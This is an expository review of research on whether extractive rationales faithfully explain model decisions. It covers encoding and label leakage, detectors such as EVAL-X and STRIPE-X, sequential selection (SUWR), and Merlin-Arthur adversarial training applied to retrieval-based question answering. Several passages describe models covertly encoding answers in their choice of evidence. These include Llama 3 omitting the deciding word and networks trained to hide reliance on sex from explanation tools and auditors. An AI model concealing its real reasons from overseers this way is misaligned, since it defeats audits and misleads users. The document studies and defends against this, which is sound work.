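One test used images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. L2X and INVASE are older methods that use joint training. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X, included as a control.

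| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A network given the complete images reached 97.8% accuracy. L2X came close to this with a single pixel, though the value of one pixel reveals almost nothing about the digit, and guessing among ten digits would be right only about 10% of the time. The L2X predictor must have used the pixel's location to identify the digit. This is a clear failure of premise 3, yet the system still meets the field's usual standard for a faithful rationale.

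The same gap appeared with chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X reached 75% with its own predictor but 54% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods by whether their selections on 50 X-rays gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

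Encoding the whole answer in the selection is an extreme case. Joint training can also produce a selector that leaves out one important input but conveys its value through the choice of other inputs. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who are tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, images of the heart will help predict whether the patient survives. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could read the troponin level and pass on only the appropriate image, and the predictor could infer the troponin result from which image it received. The rationale would never include troponin, although it mattered for every patient.

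Jethani and colleagues call such an input a control flow feature. They prove that under joint training with a length penalty, the best-scoring system leaves this feature out whenever each of its outcomes leads to a different set of other features. In three artificial datasets with one such feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47%, and REAL-X in all cases. The theory predicts that L2X and INVASE should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to a selection limit in L2X that allowed more features than needed.

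The repair date plays this part in the bridge passage. The city lifted the ban in the spring after the repair, so a repair in 1974 means lorries could cross in 1980. If the engineers had rebuilt the piers in 1984, the ban would still have been in force in 1980. A selector could read the date and pass on the sentence about the lifted ban if the repair was in 1974, or the sentence about the flood and the ban if it was in 1984. The predictor cannot tell from the phrase "the following spring" whether the ban ended before 1980. But it may have learned that it receives such a sentence only when the ban ended in time. Its "yes" would then depend on the 1974 date, which is not in the rationale.

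Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, show that this can happen without any change in the other features. In their example, a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and in cold weather. The selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. If warm and cold days are equally common, the system can omit the temperature half the time without losing accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues call the temperature a switch feature. On artificial data with two equally likely conditions, INVASE selected the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X again selected it every time. They prove only that a system with this omission rate exists and beats the intended one, but INVASE came close to the predicted 50%.

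Their remedy is to replace hidden values with random draws from the same feature's values in the data, so the predictor cannot easily tell a replaced value from a real measurement. With this change, a jointly trained system found the switch in a median of 100% of cases. The tests covered numerical data, digits and gene measurements, but not text.

Ellinson and colleagues also argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of the method. However, they assume that the set of selected features is fixed, whereas a real selector chooses it based on the input. Random replacement hides the mask, but it would not stop Zheng and colleagues' disguised black box, because the words the black box picks would still reach the predictor and convey the decision.

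### When a selection adds to its words

These cases have something in common, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn into a definition. A rationale provides the values of the selected inputs, but it also reveals that the selector picked exactly these inputs. Let v be the set of selected inputs and x_v their values. Let E_v equal 1 if the selector picks exactly v, and 0 otherwise. A rationale method encodes if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability,

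P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

A selection gives away the answer when the label still depends on which inputs the selector picked, even once their values are known. Puli and colleagues describe a selector that shows a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if a cold is more likely. Neither height nor hair colour has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the likely diagnosis from which one is shown.

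A less obvious case uses three bits. Let a, b and c be independent coin flips with values 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label y equals a with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. If c is 0, y depends on b in the same way. The selector reads all three bits and shows only a if c is 1, or only b if c is 0.

Suppose the rationale is a = 1. Someone who knew only this value would not know whether y copies a. Half the time it does, and y is then 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time y copies b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so y is 1 with probability 0.5. They would therefore put the probability that y is 1 at the average, 0.7. But someone who knows how the selector works can infer from the choice of a that c is 1, even though the rationale does not show c. They would put the probability at 0.9, because y then copies a.

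Showing c along with the copied bit would solve the problem, because the choice would then add no information beyond the visible values. Puli and colleagues call this property of non-encoding rationales "what you see is what you get".

### What the detectors can catch

EVAL-X was an early attempt to detect encoding. It scores a rationale by the average of log P(y | x_v), the log-probability of the label given the values alone. Puli and colleagues prove that a rationale method with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. To get that score, the selected values must predict the label as well as the full input does, so the choice of values adds no further information about the label. They call this *weak detection* because the result does not cover methods with lower scores.

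They want a measure that ranks every non-encoding method above every encoding one, which they call *strong detection*. Their proposal, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(E_v; y | x_v)

The last term is the information the choice gives about the label beyond what the values give, averaged over the method's rationales. It is zero exactly when the method does not encode. The researcher chooses the weight α, and Puli and colleagues use 20. For the three-bit example, both scores, computed with natural logarithms, are as follows.

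| What the selector shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the copied bit | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| The copied bit and c | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X gives the complete rationale in the last row the best score, but it ranks the encoding method above both non-encoding methods that show one bit. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding method last, and a STRIPE-X score below −0.69 is a sign of encoding. This is the average log-probability without any information about a label that is equally often 0 and 1, and a non-encoding method can't score below it.

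The threshold assumes accurate estimates. On real data, other models have to estimate both the probabilities and the penalty, and a large α magnifies any error in the penalty. The theorem also guarantees only that, for any given pair of methods, some large enough α will separate them, so a method that encodes very slightly may need an α above 20.

The ranking in the table explains how REAL-X can encode even though Jethani and colleagues designed it to prevent this. Its selector learns to maximise essentially the EVAL-X score. It does best by showing the copied bit and c if it may show two bits, but if it may show only one, the best score is −0.44, which the encoding method gets. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X with a limit of one input on simulated data of this kind, and it behaved like the encoding method on at least 80% of inputs. They also tested it on pictures with four patches, where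 a colour determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal. Limited to one patch, REAL-X always showed the relevant animal and never the colour. The earlier experiments in which REAL-X got perfect results set no hard limit of this kind.

But the REAL-X predictor does not exploit the encoding. It learned from random masks, so when it receives a = 1, it gives y = 1 a probability of about 0.7, which is what the value alone supports. It answers 1 and is right 90% of the time because the selector used c to choose the bit. Premise 3 holds for this predictor, but premise 2 fails. Encoding, as Puli and colleagues define it, therefore shows that the choice contains extra information about the label, but we need a further check to tell whether the predictor uses that information. The digit experiment with L2X provided such a check, since the pixel's value could not account for the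 accuracy.

For question answering, the concern is the hard limit on how much text a system may show. A system that may show only one sentence of the bridge passage is like REAL-X with one bit. The sentence about the lifted ban helps the predictor more than the repair date does, so the selector leaves out the date even if it shares no private code with the predictor.

Other common tests can miss encoding altogether. One of them, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the rationale, trains a new model on what remains, and gives the rationale a good score if the new model does badly. In the three-bit example, the remaining bits carry no information about y once the copied bit is gone, so the encoding method gets the best possible score. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, examine networks that read graphs, such as molecules, and select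 part of the graph as an explanation. Many of these networks can predict as well as possible while giving degenerate explanations, and most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect them. Azzolin and colleagues found that an attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of sensitive attributes, but they can also arise naturally in training.

### Masks and punctuation in text models

The evidence for text is more indirect. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a highlight that carries information in a way its readers would not expect, which might be through the pattern of marking or something arbitrary like the number of commas. A system might also treat one answer as the default and give it whenever the highlight contains no evidence for the others. In the bridge example, a selector could get the answer "no" by sending the sentence about the cycle lane.

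To test whether the pattern of marking contains such information, they trained a network to predict each system's decision from the mask alone, without any words. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent. Gaps are cases where they could not get training to work.

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
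| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Sentiment of product reviews (Elec) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| News topic, 4 classes (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Newsgroup, 20 classes (20News) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Clinical-trial questions (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

The masks predict the decision better than chance in every case except the method of Lei and colleagues on Evidence Inference, the only task here in which the system has to answer a question about a text. FRESH's masks do predict the decision better than chance on that task, although FRESH trains its two parts separately.

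A second experiment used only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters to predict the label. The same counts from the full text served as a baseline, since punctuation may itself differ between topics. Accuracy was higher with the highlights than with the full text in every comparison, by one to seven percentage points. On news topics, it rose from 41.4% to between 43.3% and 47.7%. On film reviews, it rose from 51.2% to 57.8% for the method of Lei and colleagues, but only to 52.5% for FRESH.

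Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this does not prove the predictors use these signals, only that nothing rules it out. A mask might also predict the decision even if the selector isn't using it to encode the answer. If people who dislike a film spend more words on their complaints, a selector that marks only complaints will mark more words in negative reviews. Both the mask and the marked words then indicate the label.

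The mask test can also miss encoding. In the three-bit example, the mask reveals c, but y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of c. A network that sees only the mask would do no better than chance, even though knowing which bit was chosen, in addition to its value, raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9. So the result on clinical-trial questions does not rule out encoding in the method of Lei and colleagues. A better test would compare predictions from the words alone with predictions from both the words and the mask, as STRIPE-X tries to do.

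Liu and colleagues describe how a meaningless signal can grow during training. Suppose that full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the selector happens to keep them slightly more often in positive ones. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. Training then rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews and dropping them in negative ones, which makes the sign more reliable, so the predictor gives it more weight.

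Liu and colleagues give an example from a system trained on beer reviews, following Lei and colleagues. The annotators had marked a description of the beer's appearance, but the selector kept only a full stop, and the predictor correctly answered "positive". Liu and colleagues say they picked this example for effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

For broader evidence, they trained another selector to find text in each review that would make the predictor give the wrong answer, and it succeeded very often against standard systems. After they taught the predictor to treat such text as uninformative, the success rate fell to around 50%, about what guessing would give. They take the initial high rate as proof that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But many reviews contain both praise and complaints, so some of the successes may have come from meaningful words that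 supported the wrong answer.

Their results do show that accuracy is a poor measure of rationale quality. On hotel reviews rated for service, the standard system was right 97.5% of the time, but its rationales had an F1 score of only 33.5 against the words that annotators had marked. High accuracy from a short extract, the main result reported for these systems since 2016, therefore cannot rule out encoding. A low F1 score does not prove encoding either, since a model may use real evidence that the annotators did not mark.

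### Words chosen to fit an answer

Language models that select their own evidence can encode too. In 2024, Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on invented reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, such as "resplendent" for the day and "hollow" for the movie. It then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending works like c in the three-bit example because it determines which adjective describes the movie.

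The researchers asked Llama 3 to predict the sentiment and select the words important to that prediction. To discourage encoding, they also told it to include all the words on which it had based its selection. With the ordinary ending, it selected only "hollow" in the example above. With the reversed ending, it selected only "resplendent". The selection therefore depended on the ending but did not include it, and the same thing happened in more than 70% of the data. On the model's five most common selections, the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69.

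A reader who saw only "resplendent" would conclude that the writer had called the movie resplendent, which is the opposite of what the sentence says before the correction. The test is narrow, since it used a single model that is now old and reviews built around one trick. Puli and colleagues suggest that searching for better prompts or training the model further might help. Llama 3 also read the whole review before answering, so the result concerns how it chose evidence, not how a predictor limited to the selected words would behave. Still, explicitly instructing the model to reveal everything did not work here.

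A related problem arises when a method looks for words that support a particular answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might suggest a 55% chance of readmission, but if the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may look more like 80%. The remaining words keep their usual meaning, but the selection has removed evidence against readmission.

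If a method uses the true label to choose the words, the selected words can provably predict the label better than the full text can. This is the plainest form of label leakage, and it makes the method look good in tests. A method that uses the model's predicted answer instead cannot beat the full text on average, but in particular cases it can still make that answer look more likely than it is.

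This affects the designs that answer first and select afterwards. In the bridge example, a system that has answered yes may select the sentence that makes the predictor most confident of yes. It would leave out the ban, so a reader would not learn that the passage also contained evidence for no. To avoid this, the 2023 paper recommends choosing words that keep the probabilities of *all* the answers close to those from the full text. If the full text gave 55% for yes and 45% for no, a selector following this rule would have to show evidence that leaves the reader nearly as uncertain.

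### Selecting without looking ahead

None of the remedies so far prevents the selector from using text that it then hides. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) works out what preventing this would require. Label leakage, which the paper defines in nearly the same way as encoding was defined above, occurs when knowing that this selector made the choice changes the probability of the label, even when the selected values are known. The paper adds *feature leakage*, in which the choice reveals something about the values the selector hid.

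In their example, the label is the sum of two independent bits. Predicting the sum with certainty should require both bits, but a selector can use the following scheme.

| Bits | What the selector shows | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | The first bit, which is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | The second bit, which is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The second bit, which is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each output occurs for only one pair of bits, so a predictor that knows the scheme can recover the sum and both bits, even though the selector hides five of the eight values in the table.

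Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values inside that selection. One case where changing something outside a selection changes its probability is therefore enough to expose a leak. For example, if the selector shows the sentence about the lifted ban for the original bridge passage, but the sentence about the flood when 1974 is changed to 1984, it has leaked the date. Showing that a selector never leaks is much harder because it requires ruling out every such pair of passages.

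Their condition is stricter than that of Puli and colleagues. Suppose a selector chooses between two equally informative sentences based on a word elsewhere in the passage that is irrelevant to the answer. The choice reveals that word, so it counts as feature leakage but not as encoding. The stricter condition matches premise 2 more closely because it rules out any influence of the hidden text on the choice.

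Any selector that reads the whole passage before choosing is likely to leak information through its choice. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selector called SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), which starts with everything masked. At each step, it uses only what it has already revealed to decide whether to stop and, if not, what to reveal next. It cannot hide anything it has revealed. They prove that SUWR cannot leak, because its choices depend only on text that it reveals. They also conjecture that where all combinations of input values are possible, no other kind of selector avoids leakage.

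SUWR would satisfy premises 1 and 2, since text outside the rationale can't affect the selection or the answer. It doesn't fully secure premise 3, because the predictor could still rely on, for example, the number of commas in the revealed text if that number happened to correlate with one answer in the training data.

The drawback is that the selector has to choose each sentence without access to its contents. With the question about 1980, its first choice would have to follow the same rule for every passage, such as opening the first sentence. In the bridge passage, that sentence gives only the date the bridge opened. The selector might then open the sentences about the flood and the ban, look for the end of the ban, and stop after the fourth sentence. The rationale would be four-fifths of the passage, but it would include the repair date, which is needed to tell whether the ban had ended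 by 1980.

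## Adding a selector that tries to mislead: what can be guaranteed

Another remedy, unlike SUWR, lets the selector read the whole text. It adds a second selector, which selects text to make the predictor answer wrongly. If the first selector and the predictor rely on a private code, the second selector can use that code to cause wrong answers.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture, but a selector can show a patch of sea whenever the picture contains a boat and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. A predictor that has learned this rule will always be right, although the patch itself carries no information about the answer.

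They call the predictor Arthur, the helpful selector Merlin and the hostile selector Morgana. The names come from the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. Both selectors can show only pieces of the actual picture, and Arthur doesn't know which of them sent a piece. Morgana's presence makes the code useless in four steps:

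1. Arthur has learned to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky. Morgana takes a picture of a boat and shows only its sky, so Arthur answers "island".
2. Training penalises Arthur for such mistakes but permits the answer "don't know". Arthur learns to give that answer to both sea and sky.
3. Arthur cannot tell the two selectors apart, so it also answers "don't know" when the patch comes from Merlin.
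4. Merlin learns to show pieces that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other kind, such as part of the boat.

In the bridge example, suppose Merlin shows only "The city lifted the ban the following spring" to get the answer yes. A similar passage in which the engineers rebuilt the piers in 1984 contains the same sentence, but its correct answer is no. Morgana can show the sentence from that passage, so Arthur has to answer "don't know" when shown only that sentence. If Merlin may show two sentences, it can add the one with the repair date, and Arthur can safely answer yes. The rationale now has to include the date, which a selector without Morgana could use but leave out.

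Morgana also makes the "Iran" trick harder. In the example above, 40% of the reviews containing "disappointed" were positive, and Morgana can show the word from any of them, so Arthur can no longer treat the word as strong evidence. Merlin then does better by showing "Iran" as well, which exposes the shortcut.

### Earlier designs with an opponent

Two papers from 2019 had already added an opponent. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a third network tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector if the predictor does well and the third network does worse by a set margin. A selector that signals "positive" with a full stop does badly, because the third network can still use the informative words in the rest of the text. For a beer review containing "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", a version without the third network selected ". looks",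 "no" and "no", while the full version selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

The selector can still get around this opponent. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a counterexample with four film reviews, and the following is a simple case of the same kind:

| Review | Answer | Selected words | Words left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was very good | Positive | good | The film was very |
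| The film was not bad | Positive | The, bad | film was not |
| The film was very bad | Negative | bad | The film was very |
| The film was not good | Negative | The, good | film was not |

The selector uses "The" as a code for "not". A predictor that has learned the code is always right, even though each set of selected words occurs in one positive and one negative review. The leftover words are equally uninformative, so the third network can do no better than chance. Morgana would make this predictor fail by selecting only "good" from the last review, which the predictor would label "positive".

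Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, came closer to the later design by training selectors to find evidence for different classes. For "positive", one selector picks text from positive reviews and another picks text from negative ones. Both are trained to make their selections look as if they came from a positive review, while a third network is trained to tell the two apart. Three more networks do the same for "negative". A selector can't usefully signal the class by picking a full stop, because the rival selector can pick one just as easily.

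Chang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the selectors' best strategy is to choose words that are more common in the class they are meant to support. The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class and that the selector decides on each word separately, but neither assumption suits phrases like "not good". The theorem also doesn't quantify how informative the selected words are when the networks' strategies are not optimal.

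### What the first theorem promises

Wäldchen and colleagues drop the independence assumption and derive a guarantee from two rates measurable on a test set. *Completeness* is how often Arthur gives the right answer from Merlin's selection. *Soundness* is how often Arthur answers either correctly or "don't know" from Morgana's selection. An Arthur that always answered "don't know" would be perfectly sound but have a completeness of zero.

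What a reader cares about is whether the selected piece is informative, which they measure by its precision. Let y be an input, M(y) the piece that Merlin selects from it, and c(y) its correct class. The precision of the piece is

P[c(x) = c(y) | M(y) ⊆ x]

This is the probability that another input x belongs to the same class, given that it contains the same piece. *Average precision* is the average of this probability over all inputs y. For the sea and sky code it is 0.5, no better than chance. An average precision of 1 would rule out encoding, because the piece would determine the answer no matter who selected it, and the choice of piece could add no information to the words.

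Precision is hard to measure directly because a piece of text long enough to determine an answer rarely occurs twice in a dataset. The first theorem avoids this problem by assuming the best possible Arthur and Morgana. Let ε be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails, either by not answering correctly from Merlin's piece or by giving a wrong answer to Morgana's. The theorem guarantees that Merlin's pieces have a precision of exactly 1 on some part of the dataset that covers at least 1 − ε of it.

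The proof first removes every input on which Arthur fails. Suppose Merlin's piece from one of the remaining boat pictures also occurs in a remaining island picture. Arthur answers "boat" to this piece, so Morgana could show it from the island picture and get a wrong answer. The proof would therefore already have removed that island picture.

It is tempting to conclude that the average precision over the *whole* dataset is at least 1 − ε, but this is false. Wäldchen and colleagues show why with 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits:

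| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Six pictures | One fish each | One fruit each |
| One picture | All six fruits | All six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever it can. Arthur answers A to any fish and B to any fruit. This strategy fails only on the two group pictures, because the class A picture of all the fruits contains no fish and the class B picture of all the fish contains no fruit. It therefore fails on 2 of the 14 pictures, a rate that seems low.

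Yet each fish appears in two pictures, its own in class A and the group picture in class B, so its precision is 0.5. The same is true of each fruit. If we remove the two group pictures, every fish appears only in class A and every fruit only in class B, as the theorem guarantees. The guarantee holds for 12 of the 14 pictures, but over the whole dataset a single fish or fruit gives no information about the class.

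### Allowing for imperfect players

The problem arises because Merlin's pieces are spread over many pictures in one class but crowded into a single picture in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues call this *asymmetric feature correlation* and measure it with a number κ. Among the pictures with at least one fish, the chance that a picture contains a particular fish is 1 in class B, where the group picture is the only one, and 1/6 in class A. The ratio is 6, which is also the value of κ for this dataset. In general, κ is the highest average ratio of this kind for any set of pieces and either class.

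The second theorem uses κ to give a bound for the whole dataset, and it doesn't require perfect players:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Here ε_c is the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and ε_s is the share on which Morgana gets a wrong one. Each is measured on the class where it is higher. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. α measures Morgana's skill relative to Merlin's. It is her success rate in fooling Arthur divided by Merlin's success rate in convincing him, counting only inputs that contain one of Merlin's successful pieces.

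Suppose both error rates are 5% and the classes are equally large. The theorem then guarantees an average precision of 0.90 if κ/α is 1, 0.61 if it is 10, and 0.44 if it is 20, which is lower than the precision of a useless piece. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on κ and α, which people usually can't measure.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is never larger than the number of different pieces a selector could choose from a single input. This limit alone is of little help, since it is 20 even for a selector that picks only one of 20 sentences. They suspect that datasets with a large κ are still safe in practice, because Merlin would have trouble finding the pieces that exploit it, but they leave this open. Assuming too small a κ can produce a false guarantee. If someone took κ to be 1 for the fish and fruit, the formula would guarantee an average precision of 0.71, when the true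 value is 0.5.

The other unknown is α. If an input has few parts, Morgana can try every possible selection. A census record with 14 entries, for example, has only 3,432 selections of seven. Longer inputs require a shortcut, which may miss misleading selections. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which pictures of one class have a few coloured pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Merlin shows those pixels. Pictures of the other class contain the same pixels hidden among many others, and finding them means solving a problem with no known efficient general method. Morgana fails and Arthur looks perfectly sound, although the pixels occur in both classes and carry no information. Assuming that α is 1 here would give a bound that is far too high.

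The theorems also cover only two-class problems in which every input has one correct class. Precision describes only the dataset, so if almost all its pictures of water also contain boats, water is a highly precise sign of a boat. Wäldchen and colleagues regard this as useful, since a strange but precise piece shows where the dataset may be biased. If Merlin relied on the cycle lane in the bridge example, the reader would at least see the shortcut.

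These guarantees don't prevent a hidden decision. During training, Merlin receives the correct label and searches for the piece of text most likely to make Arthur predict it. The theorems support premise 3, because they limit how much information Merlin's choice of piece can add to the words in it. They don't support premise 2, because text outside the rationale may still determine which of several informative pieces Merlin shows.

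### Tests on digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digit images, and on a table of census records. The digits are simple enough that the same piece often appears in several images, which let the researchers estimate precision directly. For example, one piece of a 4 appeared in 13 images and one piece of a 2 in 16. In tests with two digits at a time, the bound was always below the estimated precision, as it should be if κ and α are moderate. The bound was close to the estimate for large pieces but fell sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to fail to classify one of the two digits.

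They also trained Merlin and Arthur on five digits without Morgana. The pair made few errors even with very small, uninformative pieces, so the two must have used a code. When they trained with Morgana, the code disappeared and errors on small pieces became more frequent. So if very short rationales are to be informative, accuracy from them may have to fall.

The census experiment tested deliberate deception. Arthur had to accept men and reject women, and Merlin could show only one entry of each record. The researchers penalised Merlin for showing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin learned to show "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, so Arthur could discriminate by sex without the displayed entry revealing it. When the researchers trained for a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin stopped showing "sex" again,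 but accuracy dropped to 45%, which is close to guessing.

This result depended on removing two entries, "relationship" and "marital status", which are closely related to sex. When the researchers put them back, Merlin reached 71% by relying mostly on "relationship". The theorem allows this because "relationship" is informative. The method cannot settle whether showing that entry amounts to discrimination.

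For comparison, they trained ordinary networks to hide their use of "sex" from six common after-the-fact explanation methods. The networks still predicted sex with about 98% accuracy, and none of the methods strongly highlighted the entry. An auditor could use a Morgana to detect such concealment in a hiring system, but only if the Morgana were about as capable as the company's Merlin.

### Training a language model on helpful and misleading context

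*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025), a preprint revised in January 2026, applies the idea to question answering with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and a language model answers from them. The authors' affiliations include Aleph Alpha, a German AI company with a commercial interest in such systems.

Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana are two ways of masking the document based on Arthur's probabilities, not separate networks. The procedure hides one sentence at a time and records how likely Arthur is to give the correct answer, a wrong answer or the reply "Reject", meaning "don't know". Merlin then masks the 60% of sentences whose removal leaves the correct answer most likely. Morgana masks the 60% whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. The masking blocks Arthur's attention to the hidden words instead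 of replacing them with a placeholder.

For the bridge passage, Merlin might keep the sentences about the repair and the end of the ban. Morgana might keep those about the ban and the cycle lane, which could lead Arthur to answer "no".

Arthur trains on the original document and both masked versions. For the original and Merlin's version, the target is the correct answer. For Morgana's version, both the correct answer and "Reject" are valid targets, because the remaining text sometimes still contains enough evidence to answer the question. Merlin's version counts for half the training loss and the other two for a quarter each. No one has to write unanswerable questions, since Morgana produces them from answerable ones.

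The researchers express the result as information. Suppose completeness and soundness are both 90%. With κ, α and B set to 1, the second theorem guarantees an average precision of 0.8. A two-way answer with an 80% chance of being right leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the context must have supplied at least 0.28 of the one bit needed. The *explained information fraction* divides this guaranteed amount by all the information that the model's answers carry about the correct ones. The version they mainly report counts only questions that the model answers correctly from the full document, which fixes the total at one bit. A low score then reflects weak grounding rather than poor accuracy on the task.

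The experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, all small by current standards. There were three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about single passages, some of them unanswerable. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several places, and TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with documents that may contain much irrelevant text. The baselines were the original models and the same models after ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on the unmasked documents. Every model was instructed to reject questions that the context did not answer.

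Each cell below gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning first, then for training with Merlin and Morgana. Accuracy is measured on unmasked documents, and the other two measures cover only the questions that the model answers correctly from those documents.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, % | Soundness, % | Explained information fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 1B | 74 → 72 | 84 → 96 | 0.34 → 0.62 |
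| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3B | 79 → 80 | 78 → 97 | 0.39 → 0.59 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Qwen 4B | 81 → 80 | 84 → 98 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 1B | 80 → 83 | 26 → 90 | 0 → 0.31 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3B | 84 → 86 | 28 → 92 | 0 → 0.35 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 4B | 84 → 86 | 24 → 92 | 0 → 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | 59 → 57 | 91 → 91 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | 60 → 63 | 95 → 93 | 0.25 → 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 4B | 62 → 62 | 92 → 85 | 0.17 → 0.55 |

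Accuracy hardly changed, and completeness was at least 90% throughout. The largest gains in soundness were on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on it had taught the models to always answer, so their soundness fell below the 35% to 51% they had before training.

On TriviaQA, the explained information fraction rose even though soundness did not improve, and for Qwen fell. For the smallest Llama model, completeness was 99% and soundness 91% after either kind of training, yet the fraction rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The fraction must therefore depend on more than these two averages, perhaps on results for the worse of two classes, as in the theorem, so readers cannot recompute it from the published percentages.

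### How far the theorem covers open-ended answers

The theorem needs two classes, but a language model can write any answer, so Deiseroth and colleagues mark each answer as correct or incorrect. In the picture example, "boat" and "island" describe the picture itself, and precision measures how often pictures with the same piece are of the same kind. Correctness, however, is a property of the model's answer and not of the bridge passage. The score is still a reasonable summary of two error rates, but it is much less clear that it limits how informative the sentences are.

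They also assume that κ, α and B are all about 1. They argue that a large κ would occur only in malformed data, which a filter could remove, and that Morgana is at least as strong as Merlin. The fish and fruit example shows how far off a bound can be if κ is large. Morgana's strength is also uncertain, because the procedure scores sentences one at a time and could miss two that mislead only together.

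In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later company post with the same title as the preprint, Parcalabescu reports that the selections closely matched those from an exhaustive search. The second theorem implies that a weak Morgana makes the score too high unless a smaller α corrects for it, because fooling Arthur less often raises the measured soundness. Parcalabescu states the opposite, that a weak Morgana can only make the score too pessimistic.

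Another problem is that a language model may have learned the answer before it received the document. In the picture example, Arthur knows only what a selector shows, so a right answer has to come from the visible piece or from a code. The preprint's definition of soundness accepts a correct answer from Morgana's version even if no evidence is left in it. A model that had memorised every answer and ignored every document would therefore get perfect completeness and soundness.

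Some evidence suggests that the trained models did not work this way. On SQuAD, when Morgana masked nearly the whole passage, the original models again became more likely to give the correct answer, because they answered from memory. This rise disappeared after training with Merlin and Morgana. Parcalabescu also describes a stricter version in which Arthur must reject Morgana's document, so a remembered answer counts as a failure. The later tests covered models of up to 32 billion parameters and five question-answering datasets, and the score was between 0.55 and 0.6 in five of six settings.

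The company then tried a model with 30 billion parameters on 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline. The case file did not contain the answer to 22 of them. The model recognised 20 of these after training with Merlin and Morgana, compared with 11 without that training. The best of four leading commercial models recognised 16. The test was small, each model answered only once, and the company ran it itself. The test also measured whether models abstain when evidence is missing, not whether they use the right evidence when it is there.

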